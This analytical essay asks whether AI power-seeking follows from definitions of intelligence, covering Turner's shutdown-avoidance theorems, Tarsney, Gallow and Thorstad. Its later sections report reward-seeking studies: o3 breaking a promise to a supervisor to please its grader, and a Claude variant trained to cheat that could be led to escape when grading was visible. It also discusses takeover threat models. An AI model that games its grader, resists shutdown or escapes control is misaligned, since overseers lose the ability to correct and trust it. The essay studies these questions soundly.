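### A definition or a discovery?

Wissner-Gross's view includes a hypothesis about how intelligence arises, as well as a definition of the word. In his interview with Gizmodo, as in his talk, he suggested that intelligence "may actually emerge" from the effort to control all possible futures. One of his examples was an early simulation of an agent balancing on a pogo stick, in which the program found that it could break the simulation by pushing up and down in a particular way. He compared this to an AI trying to escape from a "box", a system that confines it.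 If intelligence does emerge like this, he said, one might redefine artificial general intelligence as what results from a process that tries to avoid being boxed.

He hedged these statements with "may", "if" and "might", and the article calls his principle a conjecture. He also said he had no general answer to whether such an AI would be friendly, and that agents should cooperate where cooperation opens more futures than competition. He seems to have been proposing a hypothesis about what intelligence is.

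The claim that water is H₂O began as a hypothesis of this kind. People could recognise water long before they knew about hydrogen. Chemists later discovered what it was made of, and they could have found something else. After that, it made sense to use H₂O as the test of whether something is water. Researchers might similarly recognise intelligent behaviour by ordinary means and then discover that it always consists in keeping future options open.

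But "emerge" may instead mean that striving for control causes intelligence, as practice causes skill. Intelligence would then be distinct from the striving and could have other causes. A machine that became intelligent by imitating human writing, for example, might never have tried to control anything. Wissner-Gross suggested how intelligence and striving for control might still be linked, calling it "conceivable" that an AI which keeps improving itself will tend to become better at maximising its future possibilities. This is a claim about how machines develop, and it would need its own evidence.

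To show that intelligence is option-keeping in the way that water is H₂O, researchers would first need to recognise intelligence without referring to options, for example by success at many varied tasks. They could then test the following predictions.

- Systems that learn ordinary tasks, with no credit for keeping options open, should keep more options open as they improve. The researchers should fix the horizon before they look.
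- Systems that learn only to keep options open should do well on tests that their designers didn't choose.
- A capable system that loses its tendency to keep options open should get worse at nearly everything, including tasks where options don't help.

Wissner-Gross and Freer's tool and rope puzzles show that systems that seek options can pass some tests, but they set up the puzzles themselves. The hardest prediction to meet looks to be that a system would stop being intelligent if it lost this tendency, as water stops being water without its hydrogen. A programmer could change a plus sign to a minus and make a robot seek the most cramped tile in every room instead of the most open one, and the robot would keep most of what we would call its intelligence.

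Defenders' responses to counterexamples also show how they are using the theory. A chess player who gives up her queen to force checkmate is one such counterexample. A defender who replies that her move wasn't intelligent is treating the theory as a definition, while one who counts the move as evidence against the theory is treating it as an empirical claim. A defender who keeps lengthening the horizon until the sacrifice leads to more options has made the theory impossible to test.

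If the predictions held up, the test results would give us good grounds for expecting advanced AI to keep its options open, and the new definition would just be a short way of reporting those results. Without such results, defining general AI as something that avoids being boxed could also give false reassurance, because a system that designed weapons on request but never tried to leave its box wouldn't count as general AI, however dangerous it was.

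### The same problem with "power"

Arguments for power-seeking that start from an agent's goals don't need this definition of intelligence, but they can also become true by definition, depending on what "power" means. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that if power means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and at no cost, it is "tautological" that power is useful. He adds that free birthday candles are useful in the same sense, but nobody concludes from this that advanced AI will collect them. Power in this sense also depends on an agent's goals, so if we don't know a machine's goals, we can't tell what would count as power for it, or whether its gaining power would mean that we lose some.

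Some researchers define power as having more options, which makes the claim that power is useful less trivial but also less certain. Gallow notes that more options take longer to think about, and that having more options than other people can make them resentful. He also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail.

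Carlsmith's remark that power is useful "almost by definition" is accurate, because he describes power in a footnote as, roughly, whatever is useful to many kinds of agent with many kinds of goal. He thinks the term "options-seeking" might mislead people less than "power-seeking". His definition makes it trivial that power is useful, but he treats it as an empirical question whether money, computing power or social influence is power in this sense. One of his examples is an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders earned rewards for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. Neither team earned anything directly for handling the blocks and ramps in the environment, yet the agents learned strategies that depended on controlling them.

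Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even if AI seeks power in the sense of getting into a better position to reach its goals, this doesn't show that it will disempower humanity. Its goal might be to save the whales or drink green tea. He separates three claims:

- certain things would help with a wide range of goals;
- a wide range of agents will pursue those things;
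- they will pursue them to a degree that, if they succeed, permanently disempowers humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Very few people seek control over the whole world, and he thinks this is partly because most people don't find it appealing.

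Someone who defines intelligence as maximising options skips all of these steps. By that definition, intelligent agents pursue options whether or not the options are useful to them, and "maximising" means they never have enough.

Tarsney accepts that some of his results about power are elementary, but he denies that they are tautologies. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. He leaves out the agent's goals because he wants to predict what agents will do when we don't know their goals. He then derives a tendency to choose power from the assumption that an agent picks the option with the best average result, judged by its own goals.

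Tarsney gives two reasons why this is informative. One is that an agent may give something up or take a risk to gain power. Suppose the café next door serves only tea, while one across town serves tea and coffee but may be closed, in which case you get nothing. If you value coffee at 1, tea at 0.4 and nothing at 0, you should cross town as long as the chance that the café is closed is below 60%. If you prefer tea, you shouldn't take any risk to have more options.

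Tarsney's other reason is that this kind of power covers several of the goals on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists. An agent can't affect anything once it no longer exists, so it can normally bring about a wider range of outcomes if it survives. Free information never narrows the range, because the agent can always ignore it. Money and computing power may widen the range in every direction, although he says this involves a good deal of idealisation.

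His reply seems right. An elementary result can be informative if its premises don't already contain the conclusion, and he doesn't mention seeking power in his account of either power or rational choice. The result also leaves a lot open, since in the café example whether you take the risk depends on what you like to drink.

### Does the most intelligent agent maximise empowerment?

The option-keeping argument would be much stronger if someone proved that an agent that is extremely good at reaching goals also maximises its options. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) claim to show something close to this in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*. They start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every environment that a computer could simulate and chooses the action that leads to the most reward on average. AIXI gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's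 measure of intelligence, but no real computer could run it.

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a version that predicts its own future behaviour instead of planning through every possible sequence of actions. Hayashi and Takahashi argue that as Self-AIXI learns, it comes to maximise its empowerment. They conclude that such agents seek power partly from an intrinsic drive, and not only as a way to get reward. Their main equation amounts to

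variational empowerment = empowerment − D.

- Empowerment is the usual channel capacity from actions to later states.
- D measures how far the agent's predictions of its own actions diverge from the optimal policy, added up over the horizon. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise.
- Variational empowerment is a lower bound on empowerment, like the bound that uses a guesser.

As Self-AIXI learns, D falls to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi treat this decrease as equivalent to maximising variational empowerment, and infer that the agent maximises empowerment.

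But a fall in D doesn't give the agent more control. Suppose a robot can only turn a lamp on or off, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If D is 0.7 bits, the robot's variational empowerment is 0.3 bits. When D falls to zero, its variational empowerment rises to 1 bit because the bound has become exact, but the robot still controls only one lamp. In the same way, a better guesser raised the estimate for Ann's calls from 0.20 to 0.53 bits without changing the channel.

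The agent can even end up with no control at all. Suppose the robot gets the most reward in a cell where its actions have no effect. If it learns well, it will go there and stay. D will then be zero, and its variational empowerment will equal the maximum for that cell, which is 0 bits.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) supports this reading of D. It explains that Self-AIXI uses its mixture of policies to predict its own behaviour, and that its convergence to AIXI depends on those predictions coming to match its actual behaviour. Better self-prediction can help an agent earn more reward, but it isn't the same as having more options.

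The derivation has two other weaknesses. Calculating empowerment requires the action probabilities that convey the most information, but Hayashi and Takahashi use those of the optimal policy. Over a single step, an agent that always takes its one best action conveys no information by its choice, however many actions it has. Hayashi and Takahashi also add the divergence term to Self-AIXI themselves, although their abstract describes it as an established part of Self-AIXI. The term has an adjustable weight, and setting that weight to zero gives back the original agent.

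Hayashi and Takahashi also say that maximising reward often requires an agent to seek out states where it has control. This may be true, but it is the familiar instrumental argument, and it doesn't follow from their equation. In their closing example, an agent chooses between two regions with the same short-term reward, one of which gives it more control. The example only shows that an agent will choose the region with more control if it already seeks empowerment.

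### Empowerment as what all goals share

Some people have proposed making AI safe by having it maximise human empowerment instead of its own. They reason that nearly all long-term plans, whatever their goals, require survival, knowledge and resources, so an AI that helped people get these things would serve their values without needing to know them. A stronger version defines empowerment as whatever the plans of all reasonable agents converge on, which makes it the best stand-in for an unknown goal by definition.

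That definition makes it trivially true that reasonable agents with long-term plans will pursue empowerment. But it leaves open whether anything fits the definition and, if so, whether that thing is the channel capacity that researchers calculate. If someone wants to die, or wants one particular thing today and nothing afterwards, her plans won't converge with everyone else's. Calling her unreasonable for that would again protect the claim by definition.

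Critics reply that people often want to use up their options. A tourist gives up freedom of movement to ride in a submarine, and so does an environmentalist who lets fellow protesters tie her to a tree. An AI that maximised people's empowerment would have them gather resources and never spend them. It might also try to change people so that they all wanted only power, whatever they had cared about before. Another critic imagines a person sitting at a box that encrypts her actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Her actions would make an enormous difference, but she couldn't use them to bring about anything she wanted.

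A small-scale version of the problem appeared in an experiment with a simulated lunar lander, where researchers trained an AI copilot partly to increase the pilot's empowerment. When they gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, because a craft near the ground has fewer places to go.

Defenders answer that the game is too short for a fair test. On a long mission with limited fuel, a hovering craft eventually crashes, so landing safely keeps more options open. They also accept that empowerment matches only the long-term part of what people value, and suggest that AI should learn the short-term part directly from people. This is sensible, but someone then has to decide where the short term ends and how much each part counts. Those decisions require knowledge of people's values, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

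### Turning a means into an end

The option-keeping definition also conflicts with Bostrom's thesis that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent it is. If all intelligent agents maximise their options, they all have the same final goal, or at least behave as if they did. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources or improve her own mind would only delay her. Most people would say that Sia could be brilliant at fetching milk, but the option-keeping definition implies that she is less intelligent for going straight to the shop.

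This doesn't refute the definition, because Bostrom's thesis could be false. Müller and Cannon doubt that it holds for general intelligence, and they mention Kant's view that more rational beings understand morality better and are more motivated to act on it. But Kant argued for the link between reason and morality, and anyone who links intelligence with keeping options open needs a similar argument, not just a definition.

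Sia would sensibly choose a route she can turn off if the road is blocked, so a defender might say that she does keep her options open. But this is then one of her methods for getting the milk, and she will stop using it when it no longer helps.

Another problem with the definition is that it turns an instrumental goal into a final one. Agents give up instrumental goals when those goals stop being useful. Häggström gives the extreme example of an AI that wants paperclips. It normally has good reason to protect that goal, since it will make more paperclips if it goes on wanting them. But suppose a more powerful AI orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems, threatens to destroy it and every paperclip in reach if it refuses, and offers to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeys. Obeying would lead to more paperclips, so the first AI changes its goal.

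Each extra option adds less to POWER than the one before, so an agent that wants options for the sake of reward will soon find that more of them aren't worth the effort. An agent that wants options for their own sake has no comparable reason to stop. Empowerment rises by the same amount each time the number of outcomes doubles, so an agent that maximises it has as much reason to go from 1,000 outcomes to 2,000 as from one to two.

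Whether an AI wants power for its own sake or as a means affects which evidence is relevant. Carlsmith explicitly sets aside AI that values power for its own sake, so his argument for expecting power-seeking doesn't support expecting that kind of AI. The distinction also affects what people can do about the problem. Carlsmith notes that an agent's objectives can include limits on how it may gain power. An agent that wants power only as a means may also lose interest when it can finish its task without more, whereas finishing a task gives an agent whose only goal is to have more options no reason to stop.

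### When the definition is harmless

The definition does no harm if nobody uses it to predict what other machines will do. For example, Hornischer and colleagues would have found the same labyrinths and honeycombs in their simulated crowds if they had called the agents "space-seeking" instead of "intelligent".

The circularity is also harmless when agents maximise their options because somebody built them to. An engineer who trains a robot to maximise its empowerment can predict that it will avoid getting locked in a cupboard. Hayashi and Takahashi's warning about agents that seek control applies to such robots and gives designers a reason to be careful about adding an empowerment bonus to encourage exploration.

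One way to check this kind of argument is to replace "intelligent" with "option-maximising" wherever it appears. The argument still holds for Wissner-Gross's program Entropica. Its programmers gave it the objective of keeping futures open, so it is reasonable to expect it to leave a box that limits those futures if it finds a way out. Applying the argument to the next generation of AI systems would require evidence about how developers will train them and what the systems will learn to pursue.

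## Can power-seeking be derived without assuming it?

To derive power-seeking, we need a definition of intelligence that doesn't mention power or options. Turner and colleagues define it as pursuing a goal optimally, whatever the goal is. They try to prove that agents that do this tend to reach states with more POWER, their measure of average success across many goals.

### A proof by swapping rewards

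Suppose a robot is at a junction. If it goes left, it passes through a lobby to a kitchen. If it goes right, it passes through another lobby and then chooses between an office and a workshop. It can't turn back, and it stays in the last room forever. Its goal is defined by the reward it gets in each of the three rooms, with zero reward in the lobbies.

The best direction depends on the rewards, but going right is best for most of them. The proof has four steps.

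1. Take any set of rewards that makes going left best. The kitchen must be worth more than the office and more than the workshop.
2. Swap the kitchen's reward with the office's. The office is now the best room, so the robot should go right.
3. Different sets of rewards stay different after the swap. Each set that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, and left can never have a majority.
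4. Some sets favour right both before and after the swap, such as those in which the workshop is best. These give right its majority.

More generally, Turner and colleagues prove that if one action's possible futures contain a relabelled copy of another's, the first action is optimal in at least as many arrangements of the rewards as the second. It also leads to the greater POWER in at least as many arrangements as the second does. They prove this without assuming that the robot likes having options.

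The proof also requires the copy to be exact, so it would fail if the right-hand lobby took longer to cross than the left-hand one. The robot must have no third way into the same rooms, and for the claim about POWER it must be unable to return to the junction after making the smaller choice. The environment must have a finite number of states, and the agent must act perfectly. "Most" counts every arrangement of the rewards equally, including arrangements that no developer would choose.

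A second theorem doesn't need the timing to match, but it covers only agents that maximise their long-run average reward. That average depends on where the agent ends up. Suppose it can settle in any of 99 states or enter a shutdown state, and each state has a different reward. Shutdown is then the best of the 100 in only 1% of the ways to assign those rewards to the states. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive, although few resemble the game's real score.

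An optimal agent still behaves differently from one that maximises empowerment. In the room with 25 tiles, the empowerment-maximising robot waits in the middle. A patient robot with randomly assigned rewards settles in the middle only one time in 25, because that is how often the middle tile has the highest reward. It uses its options to reach the best tile and no longer needs them once it is there.

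### An earlier result that was nearly circular

Turner's first attempt at such a theorem was less successful. Rohin Shah, later a co-author of the published theorem, and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out a problem with how Turner interpreted the result. In the 2019 blog post *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner admitted that one of the relationships in that attempt was "a bit tautological".

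The earlier theorem divided a state's POWER into contributions from the different futures available from that state. A future's contribution is the probability that it is the best one, multiplied by its average reward when it is. In the robot's case, with random rewards between 0 and 1, each room is best one time in three, and the best room is worth 3/4 on average. Each room therefore contributes 1/4, so the kitchen contributes 1/4 and the two rooms on the right together contribute 1/2.

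The theorem was that if one set of futures contributes 2K times as much POWER as another, it must be at least K times as likely to contain the best future. This is true, but we can't calculate the contributions without first knowing how likely each future is to be best, so the theorem only gives us a rougher version of what we already knew. The proof by swapping avoids this problem because it starts from a map of which places lead where, and we can check whether one part of the map contains a copy of another without knowing what is optimal.

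### When more power is a detour

The blog post also describes a case in which most optimal agents pass up power. In this case, you can go to college and then enter one of two careers, or go to trade school for a third. You can also go to college after trade school. Each career is equally likely to be the best one for you, and you care only about the long run.

Trade school gives you more POWER because it leaves all three careers open, while college leaves two. An appendix to the published paper analyses a small environment with this structure. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the best of three careers has an average reward of 3/4, and the best of two has an average reward of 2/3. But trade school is the right choice only if the third career is best, which happens one time in three. Otherwise, you should go straight to college, because trade school would only delay you.

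| First step | POWER afterwards | How often it is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Trade school | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| College | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The theorems allow this because the two first steps lead to some of the same careers. At the robot's junction, each direction leads to rooms that the other doesn't, so going one way can't be a longer route to the rooms the other way.

The counterexample is good evidence against the charge of circularity. If optimal agents sought POWER by definition, nobody could describe one that turns POWER down. Turner and colleagues present it to answer readers who suspect that the link between optimality and seeking POWER is a tautology. It also shows that the link isn't universal, so anyone who applies it to a real machine has to check the machine's circumstances.

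But a non-circular theorem can still have premises that are false of real AI systems. The premise about goals matters most, and Tarsney and Gallow each replace it with a different one.

### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney drops the assumption that an agent collects a reward at every step. His agent goes through a series of choices and chance events to a final outcome, and it can have any preferences about the possible outcomes. A plan for what to do at each choice gives a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. Tarsney defines power as the range of lotteries available to the agent.

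He then considers a "random agent", whose goals we know almost nothing about. We have no reason to think it prefers one outcome to another, we can't rule out any goal, and it isn't indifferent to everything. He asks how likely this agent is to choose the more powerful of two positions. The answer depends on what "more powerful" means, and he considers four meanings.

| Kind of power | What the more powerful position offers | How often a random agent chooses it |
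|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other position offers, and more | More than half the time |
| Interiority | The same, with room to improve on each of those lotteries in every direction | Always |
| Permuted inclusion | A relabelled copy of the other position's lotteries, and more | At least half the time |
| Permuted interiority | The same, with room to improve on each lottery in the copy in every direction | More than half the time |

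Suppose one drinks machine offers tea and coffee, and another offers both of those plus juice, so the second machine's options include all of the first's. An agent that likes juice best picks the second machine. Any other agent can get its favourite from either machine, so it can toss a coin. If each drink is equally likely to be the favourite, the agent picks the second machine two times in three.

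For interiority, suppose that both machines offer all three drinks but sometimes give you the wrong one. The first gives you the drink you ask for 50% of the time and each of the others 25% of the time. The second gives you the drink you ask for 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Anyone with any preference among the drinks will choose the second machine. Tarsney warns that such clear cases are rare, because real choices nearly always close off some options.

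Permuted inclusion gives the weakest result because extra options can be useless. Suppose the first machine has one button, which gives tea with probability 1/2, coffee with probability 1/3 and juice with probability 1/6. The second has a button with the chances of tea and coffee reversed, and another that gives coffee with probability 2/3 and tea or juice with probability 1/6 each. The second machine therefore offers a relabelled copy of the first one's lottery, plus another lottery. Anyone who prefers tea to coffee still chooses the first machine, and anyone who prefers coffee would choose the second even without its extra button, so adding that button doesn't lead anyone else to choose the second machine.

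Many positions can't be ranked by power until we know something about the agent's goals. Suppose there are four drinks. One machine lets you rule out a drink and then gives you one of the other three at random. Another gives you the drink you ask for half the time and each of the others 1/6 of the time. If you hate one drink and like the rest equally, the first machine is better, because it always gives you something you like, while the second does so only 5/6 of the time. If you like only one drink, the second is better, because it gives you that drink 1/2 of the time instead of 1/3. So which machine gives a random agent more power depends on whether random agents tend to like few drinks or most of them. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and also predict, in each case, which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

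This limits what his positive results can predict, but less so for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. That position is better than nearly all others, however fussy the agent is. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to predict more about an AI that could take over the world than about one surrounded by equally strong rivals. Even an AI that could take over might not try if it already expected to do well or would have to give up too much in the attempt.

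### An agent that could want anything

Gallow also studies an agent with random desires, the superintelligent Sia, and finds weaker tendencies. One reason is that Sia can care about how things happen as well as what happens. For Tarsney's agent, tea is the same outcome whichever machine it comes from. Sia might love tea from one machine and hate it from the other, so the larger machine no longer offers her everything the smaller one does. If each of the five combinations of machine and drink is equally likely to be her favourite, she picks the machine with three drinks 60% of the time instead of 67%.

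Gallow finds three biases in her choices.

- She tends to leave less to chance. An act with one certain result may be wonderful or terrible for her, while a gamble averages several results and is more likely to be middling. A middling act is seldom the best of three or more. With only two acts and no later choices, the odds are even.
- She tends to keep her desires. Suppose that with her present desires she can later choose between two prizes, but with new desires she would always take the first. Keeping her desires gives her two possible results and changing them gives her one. If each of the three is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times in three.
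- She tends to choose acts that allow more choices later. If she sees ten prizes one after another and can take only one, the first is her favourite one time in ten, so nine times in ten she waits.

Gallow argues that the last of these, though it sounds like keeping options open, isn't a bias towards survival or power. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one in six chance of killing her. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. The bias favours roulette, because only roulette can lead to further choices. Getting rid of humans might also leave her with fewer choices, since other people often force decisions on us. Making herself more intelligent could leave more to chance, because she can't predict what she would do afterwards.

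He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't choose either.

Gallow and Tarsney disagree partly about how little we should assume. Tarsney argues that survival gives an agent more power because a surviving agent can always do nothing, which leads to the same outcomes as if it were dead. Sia might regard being dead and sitting still as quite different. Gallow's assumption better reflects complete ignorance of an agent's goals, but we don't seem to be completely ignorant about an AI that a company has trained to get results. A robot that wants milk delivered probably doesn't care whether it is dead or idle when the milk fails to arrive. If so, Tarsney's model is closer to the truth, but that conclusion depends on knowing something about the robot's goals.

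### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

In the 2026 version of his paper, Thorstad accepts the mathematics of Turner and colleagues' theorem but denies that it supports the fear of catastrophe. He first objects that a tendency to avoid shutdown would explain why people couldn't easily stop an AI that was already trying to disempower humanity, but not why the AI was trying to do so.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of everyone else, but they haven't proved it. They also state that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. Thorstad adds that even an agent that values its options may not value them enough to cause a catastrophe.

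One answer is that people's ability to turn a machine off is itself a power, so a machine that resists shutdown has already taken some power from them. How much this matters depends on what else the machine does. Tarsney gives another answer by asking when one agent's power reduces another's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so meek that any of them could get any topping by suggesting it, so each has absolute power over the order. If they want different toppings and refuse to give way, they can't all have that power, and each can get what they want only if the others can't prevent it.

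We need two further premises to conclude that an AI that keeps its options open will disempower people: that its goals conflict with ours, and that neither side will give way. Both are plausible for some systems, but neither follows from the theorem. Tarsney leaves open exactly when a power-seeking agent will try to take power from others, as a question for later work.

### Dreamland

One of Thorstad's objections uses the theorem's own reasoning against it. Suppose the designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep. The agent can move between these states or stay in any of them, but it can never leave Dreamland. If there are three states outside Dreamland and 97 inside, the best state is inside in 97% of the ways to arrange rewards among the states. By the reasoning that made agents avoid shutdown, most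 agents should go to Dreamland and stay there.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would go to Dreamland, designers can easily make them safe. If a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much the same and treat the whole network like a single shutdown state, then we can't predict what agents will do by counting states, and the argument about shutdown fails too.

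The easy fix probably wouldn't last. A company wants an AI that does its job, so developers would train out any tendency to wander off and count sheep. A real Dreamland would also run on a computer that people could unplug, which gives an agent that loves counting sheep a reason to care about what happens outside.

Defenders can also accept that counting states is unreliable and appeal instead to the goals AI systems are likely to have. For an agent that wants a parcel delivered, shutdown and Dreamland are equally bad, because the parcel arrives in neither. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid both, however many states Dreamland contains.

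This seems the best reply, but anyone who makes it can no longer claim to assume nothing about the agent's goals. We can divide any part of the world into more states, as with the keypad that made one corner of the robot's room look full of options. To decide which differences between states count, we need to know what the agent's goals are likely to be about. Dreamland is therefore a serious problem for predicting behaviour by counting reward functions, but it gives little reason to think that an AI with a job to do would accept shutdown.

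### Could the goals easily have been different?

Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent pursues its own goals, not rearranged versions of them. For example, he would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives these outcomes would make him rob her, but that doesn't mean he was lucky to turn out as he did. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates more arrangements that favour a crime without making him more likely to commit one. Similarly, most rearrangements of a shutdown-accepting AI's goals may favour resisting shutdown, but this matters only if its training could easily have produced one of them.

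The proof doesn't require every arrangement to be equally likely. It is enough that, for each goal that favours the smaller choice, training is at least as likely to produce its swapped partner. For the robot, a goal that favours the kitchen must be no more likely than the same goal with the kitchen's and the office's rewards exchanged. Developers who want an AI to accept shutdown will try to make this condition false. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually aim for good goals, but suspect it may be hard to specify goals that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

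To show that AI systems understand what people want, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research if its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise a terrible plan, but a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do when breaking a rule helps it finish a task.

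Better evidence comes from attempts to train good behaviour directly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, researchers added a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), and the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training only on health conversations also improved its results on tests of deception and of cheating for reward. This supports Thorstad's view that an AI's goals aren't drawn at random. The reason for the improvement is still unclear, because a model that tries to please whoever is scoring it could improve on many of the same benchmarks.

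### What training strengthens

The theorems describe agents that already act perfectly. In reinforcement learning, a company instead starts with an imperfect model, lets it attempt many tasks, and strengthens whatever led to high scores. Some later theorems build on Turner and colleagues' work, and Thorstad lists one by Krakovna and Kramar (2023) that concerns trained agents. But we also need to know which tendencies real training strengthens.

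*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* offers a simple principle, that a pattern of thinking spreads to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets the pattern selected. A tendency can also spread when nobody meant to reward it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is

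change in the average trait = covariance of the trait with success / average success.

The covariance is positive if attempts with the trait tend to succeed more often. Suppose a model makes a backup before editing files in half of its attempts. It succeeds in 60% of the attempts with a backup and 40% of those without one. If training reinforces attempts in proportion to their success, the share with backups rises from 50% to 60%, even though backups are not scored. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their equation closely matched how traits changed in real language models during reinforcement learning.

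Keeping a backup keeps an option open, so option-keeping could spread in this way. It could just as easily decline if making backups took time and caused more failures, because the covariance would then be negative. The equation shows what to measure, but it doesn't imply that training favours keeping options open in general.

### Evidence of reward-seeking

The strongest recent evidence concerns reward-seeking rather than power-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They examined whether the model prioritised its grader, the automated process that scores its work, over its users or developers.

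They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

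Comparing two copies makes the result more convincing, because both had read about promises and honesty and only the parties' preferences differed. In related coding tests, the model sided with the grader more often as training went on, while its preferences between users, developers and a fictional law changed much less.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when training covers more kinds of task. A habit that works in only one of ten kinds of task is reinforced by a tenth of the training, but working out what the grader rewards can help in all ten. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out rarer than task-specific habits and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough.

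### Does this bear on keeping options open?

So far, the evidence is about reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues mention that a model might please its grader to preserve its options, for instance by avoiding modification. It might also want reward for its own sake. They deliberately chose to measure whether the model follows the grader without distinguishing these motives, so the 87% figure doesn't show whether o3 wanted to preserve its options.

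The reasoning about varied training could also apply to option-keeping, since saving copies and avoiding irreversible mistakes help with many tasks. But training would strengthen this habit only where it raises the score before the task ends. If every task stops after an hour, a model gains nothing in training from options that would become useful the next day. Pleasing the grader raises the score in every task that has a grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a related point, that reward-seeking is a plausible result of training because it is a simple goal that needs no extra instrumental reasoning. An agent that pursues options for the sake of reward must also work out that those options lead to reward.

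An experiment at Anthropic bears more directly on power-seeking. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Qi and colleagues (August 2026) deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model learned to cheat, but it still refused when urged to escape to the open internet. It could be led to escape when the prompt said that its work would be graded and the grader was clearly visible.

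Escaping would normally give a model many more options. A model that wanted options for their own sake should have been willing to escape whether or not anyone was grading it, unless it expected the attempt to fail. This model seems to have treated escape as a way to get a good grade. That fits the view that agents pursue options as a means to other goals, and it is some evidence that this model, at least, has no general drive to keep options open.

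Højmark and colleagues warn that, in the extreme, a reward-seeking model might try to seize control of the process that rewards it. Its desire for reward would then explain its pursuit of power, as in Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments, and we wouldn't need to define intelligence as keeping options open.

A more direct test would give a model two equally good ways to finish a task, such as overwriting a file or saving the result as a new one. Researchers could check whether versions of the model saved later in training choose the reversible way more often. They could also train two copies, teaching one that the old file will be needed later and the other that nobody will ever use it. If only the first copy preserves the file, the model is keeping its options open as a means to other goals. If both do, and saving a new file isn't just a habit from earlier training, the model may have come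 to value options for their own sake.
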